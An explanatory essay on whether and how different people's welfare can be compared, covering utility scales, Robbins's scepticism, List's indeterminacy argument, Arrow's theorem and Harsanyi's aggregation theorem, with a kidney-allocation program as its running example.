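# Comparing how much an outcome affects different people

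## What is compared when a decision affects several people

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgement about how one person's welfare, or an event's effect on it, compares with another person's. Philosophers often prefer the word "well-being", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes from moral and aesthetic value. For example, giving money to charity may be a good act, but it is still an open question whether it is good for the giver.

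People often compare how much an outcome affects different people, as when a nurse decides which patient to see first or a council decides which street will get the lorries. Economists and philosophers disagree over whether such judgements can be true or false and, if they can, what makes them so. These comparisons now matter for software too. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI system whose decisions affect more than one person faces a problem of social choice, the field that studies how to turn many people's conflicting preferences into one ranking of outcomes. They test their methods on human judgements about, among other things, who should get a donor kidney.

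### Levels and units

Suppose a hospital network uses a program to assign donor kidneys, and one kidney could go to either of two patients. Carla is 70, and her heart and kidneys are failing. A transplant would spare her dialysis for the year or two she probably has left. Dev is 35 and copes fairly well on dialysis. After a transplant, he could expect fifteen years with a working kidney. The program's current rule gives Carla priority. Changing the rule would give the kidney to Dev instead.

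Saying that Carla is worse off than Dev is a level comparison, which concerns where two people stand. Saying that Dev would gain more from the kidney than Carla would lose by going without it is a unit comparison, which concerns the size of two changes. "Whom does this decision affect more?" is always a question about units. Here the unit comparison favours Dev, and the level comparison favours Carla.

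The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* formally defines two kinds of comparison. A level comparison puts one person's welfare in outcome x at or above another person's welfare in outcome y. A unit comparison gives the ratio of one person's gain or loss between two outcomes to another person's gain or loss between two outcomes. Ranking outcomes by total welfare needs only unit comparisons, while ranking them by the welfare of the worst-off person, which economists call maximin, needs only level comparisons.

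Some comparisons of welfare levels and of welfare differences seem beyond dispute. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and by more than a child with an extra scoop of ice cream is better off than a child without one. It is hard to identify the basis for such judgements, and harder still to supply it to a program. A program cannot measure Carla's or Dev's welfare directly. Much of the data it can use consists of choices, which economists summarise with the notion of utility.

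### What a utility number means

A utility function does no more than assign numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes a person prefers get higher numbers. Kopec and Wang warn in *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utility in this sense is not welfare, money or happiness.

If only the order of preference matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Someone who likes tea best, then coffee, then water could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 2 and 1. Economists call this ordinal utility. It doesn't show whether the step from water to coffee is larger than the step from coffee to tea, because the gaps between the numbers can be any size.

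The missing information comes from choices between gambles. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles meet certain conditions of consistency, each outcome can be given a number so that the gambles' expected values rank them as the person does. A gamble's expected value is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. In Kopec and Wang's class exercise, Kopec, a vegetarian, gives beef jerky a utility of 0, cheese 0.1, a Snickers 0.3 and a snack bar 0.6. The 0.3 describes Kopec's preferences between gambles rather than how a Snickers tastes. Kopec would find a Snickers for certain as good as a coin toss between the snack bar and the jerky, since half of 0.6 plus half of 0 is 0.3. By the same reasoning, the cheese is as good as a one-in-six chance of the snack bar, with jerky otherwise.

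Multiplying all four numbers by ten and adding five gives jerky 5, cheese 6, the Snickers 8 and the bar 11. The coin toss between bar and jerky has an expected value of 8, so it still matches the Snickers, and the ranking of all other gambles is unchanged too. In general, if U represents a person's preferences over gambles, so does aU + b, for any positive a and any b. The choice of b sets the zero and the choice of a sets the unit, and the person's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. The ratios between differences stay the same under every such change. For example, on both scales the step from jerky to Snickers is three times the step from jerky to cheese.

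According to Bernoulli's hypothesis, that ratio also measures welfare, so the Snickers would do Kopec three times as much good. Philosophers disagree about the hypothesis. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) lists Amartya Sen and John Weymark as contesting it, and John Broome and Greaves herself as defending it. One reason for doubt is that choices between gambles also reflect attitudes to risk. A person who refuses an even bet may care less about the possible gain than about the possible loss, or may simply dislike betting, and the resulting numbers are the same in both cases. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only helps us compare changes in one person's welfare, not changes in different people's welfare.

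Kopec and Wang compare the difficulty with temperature. Fahrenheit and Celsius also have arbitrary zeros and units, but we can convert 68°F to 20°C because both thermometers can be put in the same glass of water. Two people's utilities can't be measured against a common object in this way. Each set of numbers represents how one person ranks prospects, and no observation of either person's choices reveals how many of one person's units equal one of the other's.

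### Ana and Ben

For example, Ana and Ben must share the result of a choice between X and Y. Ana prefers X, with a utility of 1 for X and 0 for Y, while Ben prefers Y, with a utility of 0 for X and 3 for Y. The totals are 1 for X and 3 for Y, so a program that maximises the sum chooses Y.

Dividing Ben's numbers by ten gives him 0.3 for Y and 0 for X. The totals are then 1 for X and 0.3 for Y, so the program chooses X. Ben still prefers Y and would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles, because only the unit has changed. Dividing his numbers by anything more than three reverses the decision.

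Moving Ben's zero has a different effect. In the table, Ana's numbers stay fixed at 1 for X and 0 for Y. The table compares the rule that maximises the total with maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the lower of their two numbers.

| Ben's utilities for X and Y | Totals for X and Y | Choice by total | Lowest number in X and in Y | Choice by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 | Y | 0 and 0 | tie |
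| 0 and 0.3 (divided by ten) | 1 and 0.3 | X | 0 and 0 | tie |
| 5 and 8 (five added) | 6 and 8 | Y | 1 and 0 | X |
| −5 and −2 (five subtracted) | −4 and −2 | Y | −5 and −2 | Y |

All four rows describe the same Ben. Adding or subtracting a constant never changes which option has the higher total, because it changes both totals equally. It can change the choice by maximin, which depends on whether Ana or Ben has the lower number, and so on where the zero was arbitrarily placed.

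Rescaling a person's utilities is equivalent to weighting that person. Dividing Ben's utilities by ten has the same effect on the totals as giving him a weight of one tenth. Wojtowicz and colleagues write their total as a sum with an explicit weight for each participant. We can tell very little about whether equal weights are impartial until we know what unit each person's utilities use.

One way of estimating utilities does fix the unit. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit each participant's utilities with a standard model of noisy choice, in which a larger difference in utility between two options makes a person more likely to pick the one with higher utility. In that model, a difference of 3 means that Ben picks Y about 95 percent of the time, and a difference of 0.3 means that he picks it about 57 percent of the time, so his utilities divided by ten would no longer fit his choices. But this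 unit measures how consistently a person chooses. A man who takes tea over coffee every morning gets a large difference, and a woman who wavers between two treatments for a serious illness gets a small one, though he clearly doesn't have more at stake.

How much the unit matters in practice depends on how people disagree. If Ana and Ben both preferred X, X would have the larger total on every scale, and no one would need to compare the strength of their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that participants in their kidney and food-distribution data differed mostly in how strong their preferences were, whereas participants who judged trolley problems and chatbot answers differed in which option they preferred. An arbitrary unit is most dangerous in data of the second kind, where one person counts as a gain what another counts as a loss.

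### Three accounts of welfare

Whether anything could settle the exchange between Ana and Ben depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification but acknowledges that Parfit's has become the standard one.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured an experience by how long it lasts and how intense it is. Desire or preference theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as understanding, friendship, accomplishment and freedom, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

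In the case of Carla and Dev, a hedonist would compare the pain and exhaustion each of them faces with and without the kidney. These are difficult to measure, but there is something to measure, and Greaves and Lederman suggest that similarity between brain states could ground the comparison. An objective-list theorist would compare years of life, the ability to work, and time with friends and family, all of which one person can have more of than another. A preference theorist has Carla's ranking of outcomes and Dev's, and each ranks getting the kidney near the top. Even if both rankings were complete and accurate and covered every gamble, nothing in them would connect a place in one with a place in the other.

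Refining the preference theory does not make different people's preferences comparable. Preference theorists usually discard preferences that rest on false beliefs, are circular, or are not about the person's own life. (The last restriction would exclude most of what people express when they judge which stranger should receive a kidney.) Each restriction applies to one person's ranking at a time, so there are still as many separate rankings as people.

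The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice treats pleasure, rather than preference satisfaction, as harder to compare, because only the person who has an experience can know what it is like. It adds that a preference theorist could create a common scale by assigning one value to everyone's most preferred outcome and another to everyone's least preferred outcome. But the article doubts that the result would be fair, because a person content with cheap food would count as no better off eating it than someone satisfied only by caviar would be eating caviar.

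These two verdicts seem to me to concern different difficulties.

When we compare people's pleasure or pain, there may be a fact about whose pain is greater that no outsider can check. Comparing preferences raises a deeper problem, because it is unclear what would make one person's preference stronger than another's. Theorists can create a common scale by giving everyone's best outcome the same value, but that assumption doesn't come from people's preferences.

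### The rival answers

Opinion on whether utility can be compared between people varies by profession. Kopec and Wang quote a group of computer scientists who say the existence of comparable utilities is "rarely disputed" and an economist who calls comparisons of utility "scientifically impossible". There are four main positions between these two views.

Sceptics hold that comparisons between people are impossible, or at least that they only express the judge's own values. This view makes it hard to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining separate rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, replacing the rankings with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities does not help unless those utilities are comparable between people. Greaves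 and Lederman find this consequence too serious to accept, and take it as given that some comparisons are true.

A second group tries to compare people by using a richer kind of preference, called an extended preference. For example, someone may prefer being Carla with a new kidney, with all of Carla's tastes, to being Dev without one. This preference ranks two people's situations in a single ordering, which ordinary preferences never do.

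Other theorists set the scale by rule. They might score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, add up the scores, and defend the rule as fair without claiming that it measures how much anyone really gains.

The remaining answer is to compare something people can observe in common instead of utility: what each person is able to do and be, the money each would accept or pay, the satisfaction each reports, or the severity of the harm each suffers. A program that assigns kidneys by expected years of life already does this, and its designers have to defend the claim that a year is worth as much to one patient as to another.

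## The case that welfare cannot be compared between people

Sceptics doubt that the designers of the kidney program could ever defend that claim, for four reasons that people often run together. First, no one can observe another person's mind. Second, a comparison between two people expresses a value judgement, which has no place in science. Third, people's choices fit many incompatible comparisons equally well. Fourth, a preference belongs to one person, so there may be no fact about how two people's preferences compare. Each reason needs a separate reply. Better brain scans, for instance, might ease the worry about observation but not the worry about values.

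### Looking into other minds

The English economist William Stanley Jevons, who helped found the modern theory of utility, wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but that no one could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling. He concluded that every mind is "inscrutable to every other mind."

Suppose Ben feels everything ten times as intensely as Ana. A cup of tea gives him ten times her pleasure, but the walk to the café also gives him ten times her discomfort. He therefore makes the walk whenever she would, and his choices don't reveal the difference. The argument depends on the ratio being the same for every feeling. If Ben felt ten times Ana's pain but the same pleasure, for example, his behaviour would differ from hers.

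*The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) reprints the whole passage, in which Jevons goes on to claim that economists do not need comparisons anyway. He argues that each person weighs motives only against other motives in the same mind, and that Ben is part of the outside world to Ana. That may be a good reason to leave comparisons out of a theory of how individuals trade, but it does not help an official who has to decide for Ana and Ben together. Levy and Peart add that Philip Wicksteed, a later economist who shared Jevons's doubts, wrote about people who compare themselves with others without difficulty.

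We cannot observe a stranger's pain or preferences directly, yet we form well-founded beliefs about both. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, points out that sceptics need not deny that torture or unemployment is bad for the person who suffers it. If indirect evidence can support that belief, the privacy of minds can't be what rules out comparisons. Part of Jevons's worry remains, however. If one person felt everything more strongly than another by a constant ratio, nothing anyone could observe would be different.

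### Robbins on science and value

Lionel Robbins turned Jevons's doubt into a rule about what economists may claim as scientists. His *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) attacked a popular argument for redistribution. The argument holds that moving money from the rich to the poor raises total welfare, because each extra pound matters less to a person who already has many. But that premise compares the value of successive pounds to one person, not the value of a pound to different people. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* recounts Robbins's objection that a rich person could in principle get far more satisfaction from money than a poor one, and that economists have no test to rule this out.

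Robbins granted that people compare satisfactions in daily life, but he thought the comparisons rest on convention because people's assumptions vary across times and places. This is a weak argument, since beliefs about what causes disease have also varied widely, and those causes aren't a matter of convention. The lack of a test is a better argument, but it doesn't turn a comparison into a value judgement. "The poor man would gain more" is a descriptive claim even if nobody can check it. To conclude that such comparisons are value judgements, Robbins also needs the premise that people fill the gap in the evidence with an assumption they accept for moral reasons.

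Robbins replied to the economist Roy Harrod in 1938, in a piece that appears in a later collection as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997). Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the reply at length. Robbins opened by stressing that the practical implications of their disagreement were "very slender". He wanted economists who claim that redistribution raises social welfare to state the assumption behind the claim, that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He wrote that this assumption comes from outside economics and that its justification is more ethical than scientific. He accepted it himself, describing his politics as "provisional utilitarianism", and found it morally revolting, in most cases, for political calculations to treat people as unequal. He and Harrod agreed that economists should make such assumptions and work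 out what follows from them.

Later writers have credited Robbins with a much stronger view. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the whole profession that comparisons are "meaningless", which the Mises Wire article calls a myth. The article is a partisan source, but its bias makes this claim more credible, because its publisher promotes the Austrian School of economics, whose leading figures did want to ban comparisons and would have gained from keeping Robbins as an ally. Still, the myth has some basis in what he wrote. In 1932 Robbins declared that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions" of different people, and a reader who knew only that sentence would think he meant that comparison is impossible. Scarantino also argues that many of Robbins's critics in the 1930s understood him well enough but disagreed that economics could or should be free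 of values.

Economists nevertheless moved towards Robbins's view. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, both former members of his London circle, launched a "New Welfare Economics" meant to avoid comparisons by judging a change on whether the winners could compensate the losers. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, describes avoiding comparisons as the dominant view around the middle of the century, and notes that many subfields of economics now accept them. Even while the sceptical view dominated, economists tolerated progressive taxes and national insurance, and Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argues that the case for both presupposes comparisons. Robbins's 1938 position removes this inconsistency because it allows a government to act on a comparison as long as it admits the moral assumption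 involved.

The assumption that people have an equal capacity for happiness is substantial. Francis Edgeworth, a utilitarian economist of the generation after Jevons, held that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others, so he refused to conclude that an equal distribution would produce the most happiness. On Robbins's view, the designers of the kidney program may not present "Dev would gain more than Carla" as a finding of medical science, but they may still act on it if they say what they have assumed.

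### What choices and bodily signs leave open

The philosopher Christian List makes Jevons's point about the constant ratio precise in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), which starts from the relation between a theory and its evidence. A theory fits a set of observations if it implies them. The observations determine the theory only if they also imply it. When they don't, they are also consistent with a rival theory that contradicts the first, and the evidence underdetermines the choice between the two. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that there is also no fact about which rival is correct. A physicist can accept that the evidence underdetermines a theory and still believe that the theory is true.

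List borrows a case from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist notices that speakers of an unknown language assent to "Gavagai!" exactly when she would assent to "Rabbit!". She naturally translates it as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "temporal stage of a rabbit" fit her observations equally well if she adjusts her translations of other sentences to match. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, so more observation won't help her choose. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. He still thought translation was possible. Translators settle on a simple, conventional scheme, and within that scheme, whether two sentences mean the same has a definite answer.

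In List's parallel, utilities take the place of meanings. We can't observe another person's utility, so we attribute it based on what the person does. A theory consists of a utility function for each person and assumptions about how utility is reflected in behavior, such as that people normally choose what gives them more of it. Given a theory, we can compare people's utilities by arithmetic. List then asks whether evidence could rule out enough theories that the remaining ones agree about those comparisons. To test this, he assumes far more evidence than anyone will ever have.

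Even if we knew everyone's complete preferences over all options and gambles, we could not compare their levels or units of utility, because the zero and unit of each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern scale can be set independently. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, illustrates this with two people who each have a best option that scores 1, a worst that scores 0 and a middling one that scores 0.5. The matching scores don't show that they want their middling options equally, because the evidence also fits the hypothesis that one of them wants everything ten times as much as the other.

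In what List calls a utopian best case, we also have bodily signs, such as facial expressions, heart rate, neural activity or speed of choice, all measured on a single scale for everyone and always in line with each person's own preferences. Imagine a meter that reads 7 when Ana gets X and 7 when Ben gets Y. These readings show equal utility only if the meter converts utility into readings in the same way for both people. If Ben has ten times Ana's utility but his body registers each unit a tenth as strongly, the meter still reads 7 for both. Further readings could not reveal the difference, because all of Ben's readings pass through the same unknown conversion, as do all of Ana's through hers. So even the richest evidence cannot settle the comparison unless we assume that the conversion is the same for everyone.

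List distinguishes three attitudes to that assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because utility just is some state of the brain. A pragmatist, such as the economist John Harsanyi, thinks good scientific method requires it, because it is unwarranted to suppose that two people who are alike in everything observable differ in some hidden way. A sceptic replies that scientists have no reason to suppose anything about hidden differences, including that there are none.

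### Closing the gap

List argues that we can compare people without first refuting the sceptic, just as translators work without refuting Quine. One way is to assume, as a working convention, that the conversion is the same for everyone. English speakers similarly assume that other English speakers mean rabbit by "rabbit", and drop the assumption if they find evidence against it.

His other way, which needs no bodily signs, is to pick two situations that matter morally, such as severe deprivation and having plenty, and stipulate that moving from the first to the second is the same gain for everyone. Suppose Ana's utility function puts those situations 5 units apart and Ben's puts them 30 apart. Ana's gain of 1 from getting X rather than Y is then a fifth of the step, while Ben's gain of 3 from getting Y rather than X is a tenth of it, so the case for X is stronger. Dividing all Ben's numbers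 by ten no longer reverses the decision, because it shrinks his step to 3 units and his gain to 0.3, which is still a tenth. If we also stipulate that everyone is equally well off in deprivation, and equally well off with plenty, we can compare levels too. List allows different reference situations for different people, since what counts as deprivation may vary.

List calls these solutions non-arbitrary but not purely empirical. They are non-arbitrary in the sense that one can give reasons for the stipulation, for example that nobody's destitution should count for less than anybody else's. But that is a moral reason, of the kind Robbins thought economists were relying on all along.

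Rossi rejects Harsanyi's argument that good method supports comparing people's welfare. He discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which Adam and his sister Eve must share one can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive, while Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and can take or leave clam chowder. They agree on the chowder, and the obvious explanation is that Adam's preference is stronger. Rossi replies that the agreement shows only that the children believe this. He argues that we can explain everything each child does by the strength of that child's preferences relative to one another, so the claim that Adam's are stronger than Eve's explains nothing further. He also thinks it is unclear whether simplicity is a reason to think a theory true.

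A defender of Harsanyi could answer that one law connecting strength of preference to grimaces is simpler than a separate law for each child. Even if Rossi is right, his objection is a problem for people who treat comparisons as discoveries. It is much weaker against List, who claims only that we can make comparisons for good reasons.

### Whether there is anything to compare

Some sceptics go further and deny that there is any fact about how one person's welfare compares with another's. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto held that the satisfactions of two people are quantities of different kinds, which we can neither add nor compare. "No bridge, as the English say", he wrote, in a passage that Drakopoulos quotes. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist who founded modern social choice theory, took the view in 1951 that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning".

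The argument that welfare cannot be compared between people starts from the lack of a link between Carla's ranking of outcomes and Dev's. On this view, ordinary preferences contain no such link, so we could not find one by observing them more closely.

Obvious cases weigh against the claim that welfare cannot be compared between people. Most people will be more confident that Queen Victoria was better off than a Roman slave than they are in any premise of a sceptic's argument. Rossi describes an "error theory" that the sceptic could use in reply, on which people sincerely believe such comparisons but no fact makes them true. That is hard to accept in this case. A more plausible response is that the comparison is true because of facts about food, safety, freedom and suffering, not the strength of anyone's preferences. But a sceptic who gives this response concedes that some comparisons of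 welfare are true and that welfare involves more than preferences.

So the argument from the nature of preferences counts only against preference theories of welfare. List notes that comparing people's incomes, or the health care they can get, raises only practical problems, though these comparisons may not be the ones that matter morally. The obvious cases have limits too, since they involve enormous gaps and offer little guidance on whether fifteen years with a working kidney does Dev more good than a year or two without dialysis does Carla.

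Pareto did not keep to his denial that welfare can be compared between people. Drakopoulos reports that when Pareto discussed how a collectivist society should distribute goods, he assumed that someone had solved the problem of comparison.

### What is left without comparisons

Anyone who rejects comparisons between people can still use the Pareto criterion, under which one outcome is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Applying it takes only each person's own ranking. Transplanting the kidney into Dev is better than throwing it away, for example, if Dev wants the kidney and nobody prefers to waste it. But the criterion can't rank two outcomes when people disagree about which is better, even if one person has far more at stake. So it can't rank giving the kidney to Dev against giving it to Carla, or Ana's X against Ben's Y. A vaccine that saved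 a thousand lives and cost one unwilling taxpayer a pound would not count as an improvement under this criterion.

Coakley suspects that no state in recorded history has adopted a policy that left nobody worse off. He has a standing bet on it, and says that no proposed counterexample has survived scrutiny. A colleague joked that if someone found such a policy, Coakley would lose the bet and be worse off, so the policy would fail the test. If a policy must leave nobody worse off, even a loss that small is enough to rule it out.

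Perhaps a cleverer rule could extract more from the same rankings. Arrow studied rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return one ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to be consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. He imposed four further conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings.
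- The weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B may depend only on how individuals rank A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.

Independence is the least obvious of these conditions. Suppose a council must send lorries down Mill Lane, Station Road or Park Road, and asks five residents to rank the three. A first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Three residents rank Mill first, Station second and Park third. The other two rank Station first, Park second and Mill third. Station gets 7 points, Mill 6 and Park 2, so the lorries go down Station Road. Then those two residents move Park below Mill. Mill now gets 8 points, Station 7 and Park none, so the lorries go down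 Mill Lane. No resident has changed their ranking of Mill against Station, yet the group's ranking of the two has reversed. Independence rules out any method that allows this.

Majority voting on each pair of streets satisfies independence, but it can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If one resident ranks the streets Mill, Station, Park, another ranks them Station, Park, Mill and a third ranks them Park, Mill, Station, then majorities prefer Mill to Station, Station to Park and Park to Mill. Arrow proved that, with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule that returns a consistent ranking meets all four conditions, because any that meets the first three makes somebody a dictator.

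Arrow's theorem assumes that welfare cannot be compared between people and shows what follows, so it does not prove that comparisons are impossible. List restates the theorem in terms of utilities and adds the requirement that the group's ranking stay the same when the numbers change in ways that carry no information. He then shows that the impossibility disappears if any one of three kinds of comparison is meaningful: comparisons of levels, comparisons of units, or judgements of whether each person is above or below a zero that is the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain. Amartya Sen did much of the work of extending Arrow's framework in this way. A sceptic who accepts the theorem must therefore reject one of Arrow's conditions or stop ranking outcomes for the group.

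### Treating the problem as one of evidence

Coakley gives up independence and argues that the sceptics have mistaken a shortage of evidence for an impossibility. In his example, ten students go into a room one at a time, and each cuts a piece of red string and a piece of blue. Nobody measures the pieces, but seven students report that their red piece is longer and three that their blue piece is. If that is all we know, Coakley argues, we should believe that the red pieces are longer in total. We might be wrong, because one student, Robert, may have cut more blue string than everyone else cut of both colours. But we have no evidence that he did, and it would be biased to give his report extra weight just because he might have.

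Coakley rests this on two principles, unbiasedness and coherence. Unbiasedness requires us to treat everyone's information alike unless we have some reason not to, and coherence requires our beliefs about a total to follow our beliefs about its parts. From these he derives a rule for welfare that needs only rankings. Each option's score is the number of times a person is better off with it than with some alternative, minus the number of times a person is worse off with it. We should expect the option with the highest score to contain the most welfare. Applied to the five residents' original rankings, the rule gives Station 4, Mill 2 and Park minus 6. The points system gave the same order, and the two methods always agree.

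His rule therefore violates independence, and he argues that any sound method of forming beliefs must do so. Suppose we are at first more confident that A contains more welfare than B than we are that A contains more than C. If we then learn that everyone is exactly as well off in B as in C, the two claims become equivalent, and we must be equally confident of both. Independence, read as a rule about beliefs, forbids this adjustment because it treats information about B and C as irrelevant to how A compares with either. This is a good reason not to form beliefs that way, but it has less force against Arrow, whose rule receives everyone's full rankings at once, so no new information arrives later. A council may also want independence for a different reason, to stop residents from changing the result of a vote by moving a hopeless option up or down their lists.

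The rule's dependence on other options also causes trouble for Coakley, as one of his examples shows. A king can take all of a peasant's property, take half, or take three-quarters on condition that the king himself spends a week digging turnips, which he hates. The king prefers these options in that order. The peasant would rather lose half than three-quarters, and three-quarters than everything. On these rankings, the rule puts taking everything above taking three-quarters and digging. Coakley calls this result absurd and blames the choice of options, which he says should reflect all the alternatives we could have evidence about, not just those on offer.

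But it is hard to say which list of options would be unbiased. Suppose we add two more, in which the king takes four-fifths and digs for a fortnight, or takes nine-tenths and digs for three weeks. If the king hates digging turnips enough to rank these last, the rule now puts taking three-quarters and digging above taking everything. Nobody has changed how they rank the original options, and the rankings don't show which list is fair.

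Coakley also answers the claim that there is nothing to compare. If desires have an absolute strength in the brain, then total welfare is a quantity like total length, and even a well-founded belief about it may be false. If the only facts are comparative ones, such as that Dev wants the kidney more than he wants a holiday, then nobody can secretly be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, a person whose satisfactions outweigh everyone else's. Total welfare is then whatever results from combining the comparative facts without bias. Coakley offers two grounds for combining them that way, Harsanyi's rule against supposing hidden differences and equal moral concern for everyone. Anyone who relies on the second has returned to Robbins's 1938 position that comparisons rest on a moral assumption because observation cannot establish them.

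Rankings alone still give us little basis for comparing two people. If Carla and Dev both want the kidney and we know nothing else, Coakley's rule gives a tie. On rankings alone, it would also give a tie between a slaveholder's wish to keep a slave and the slave's wish to be free. Coakley replies that we know far more than the two rankings. We know a great deal about what slaves endured and what slavery denied them, which is why the tie strikes us as outrageous. Much of what we know is about what such a life was like for the person living it.

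## Comparing by imagining oneself in another person's position

Most people who try to judge how bad slavery was for a slave imagine living that life. John Harsanyi built a theory of comparison on this habit, which he called "imaginative empathy" in a passage that Adler quotes. We imagine being in another person's position, with that person's tastes, education and values as well as their income and health, and consider what we would then prefer. If she didn't imagine having a sailor's tastes, a woman who dreads the sea would judge his life by how miserable she would be on a ship. A preference between two such positions is called an extended preference.

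Harsanyi wanted comparisons in order to defend utilitarianism. Bentham said to add up the good and bad an act does to each person, but as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham gave no reason for adding the numbers rather than combining them in some other way. From the 1950s on, Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding utilities, but only the one about an impartial observer involves imagining other people's lives.

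### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's observer has to rank outcomes for a society without knowing which member of it she will be. She has an equal chance of being each person, with that person's body, circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi thought that the moral point of view gives equal weight to everyone's interests, and that a rational choice made without knowing who one will be does the same.

The observer first ranks positions, such as being Carla with a new kidney or being Dev without one, along with gambles between them. If her ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, it gives each position a number. Suppose being Carla is worth 10 without the kidney and 25 with it, and being Dev is worth 40 without it and 80 with it. Since the observer is equally likely to be either patient, an outcome is worth the average of its two positions. Giving Carla the kidney is worth 32.5, the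 average of 25 and 40. Giving it to Dev is worth 45, the average of 10 and 80, so she chooses Dev.

When she compares two positions that are both Carla's, she uses Carla's tastes, so she must rank outcomes and gambles for Carla exactly as Carla does. Her numbers for Carla can therefore differ from Carla's own utilities only in their zero and unit, and the same goes for Dev. She maximises a weighted sum of the two patients' utilities.

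The weights depend on how she ranks being Carla against being Dev. Another observer might agree about everything else but put being Carla with the kidney at 90. For her, giving Carla the kidney is worth 65, so she chooses Carla. Both observers respect each patient's preference for getting the kidney. The argument yields a single answer only if all observers have the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi claimed they would.

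The American philosopher John Rawls started from a similar veil of ignorance and arrived at maximin. With the first observer's numbers, maximin favours Carla, because the worse-off patient is at 25 if Carla gets the kidney and at 10 if Dev does. Greaves calls maximin a highly non-standard theory of choice, and it does ignore how likely each position is. But Harsanyi's approach is awkward too, because his observer gambles on her own behalf and might accept a small chance of being a slave for a large chance of owning one. Someone can think this bet is reasonable for her and still deny that it shows which society is better.

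### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument needs no observer. It starts from the preferences that individuals have, together with a ranking of outcomes and gambles for society as a whole, and imposes three conditions:

- Each individual's preferences between gambles meet the conditions for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.
- Society's ranking of gambles meets them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, society ranks them as equally good. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

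These conditions imply that W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + ... + aₙUₙ, where W is society's utility, U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities, and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights.

The example of Ana and Ben shows why. As before, Ana's utilities for X and Y are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 3. A compromise, Z, has a utility of 0.5 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben. These equal their expected utilities from a coin toss between X and Y, so both are indifferent between Z and the toss. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too. Society also values a gamble at its expected utility, so the toss, and therefore Z, must be worth the midpoint between W(X) and W(Y).

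The general proof uses the same reasoning. Pareto indifference means that W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. When two prospects are mixed in some proportion, the list and W both mix in that proportion. So W must be a straight-line function of the list, in which each unit of Ana's utility adds one fixed amount and each unit of Ben's adds another. Those amounts are the weights, and a suitable choice of society's zero removes any constant. Pareto indifference alone would allow a negative weight. Greaves makes the weights positive by using a stronger condition, that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

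The theorem does not determine what the weights are. With a weight of 1 each, Y beats X by 3 to 1. If Ana's weight is 10 and Ben's is 1, X beats Y by 10 to 3. Both rankings meet every condition, and so would one that gave Ana a weight of a million. We can always choose units that make every weight 1, but changing a person's unit has the same effect as changing their weight, so weights of 1 don't show that people are treated equally. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi proved at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Other theorists get equal weights by adding a condition of anonymity, under which swapping two people's numbers doesn't change the ranking. This condition is reasonable only if the numbers already mean the same thing for both people.

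The theorem is therefore of little use for making comparisons, because it takes society's ranking as given. An official who already has a ranking could work out from it how heavily she counts each person, but the designers of the kidney program have no ranking yet and would have to choose the weights themselves.

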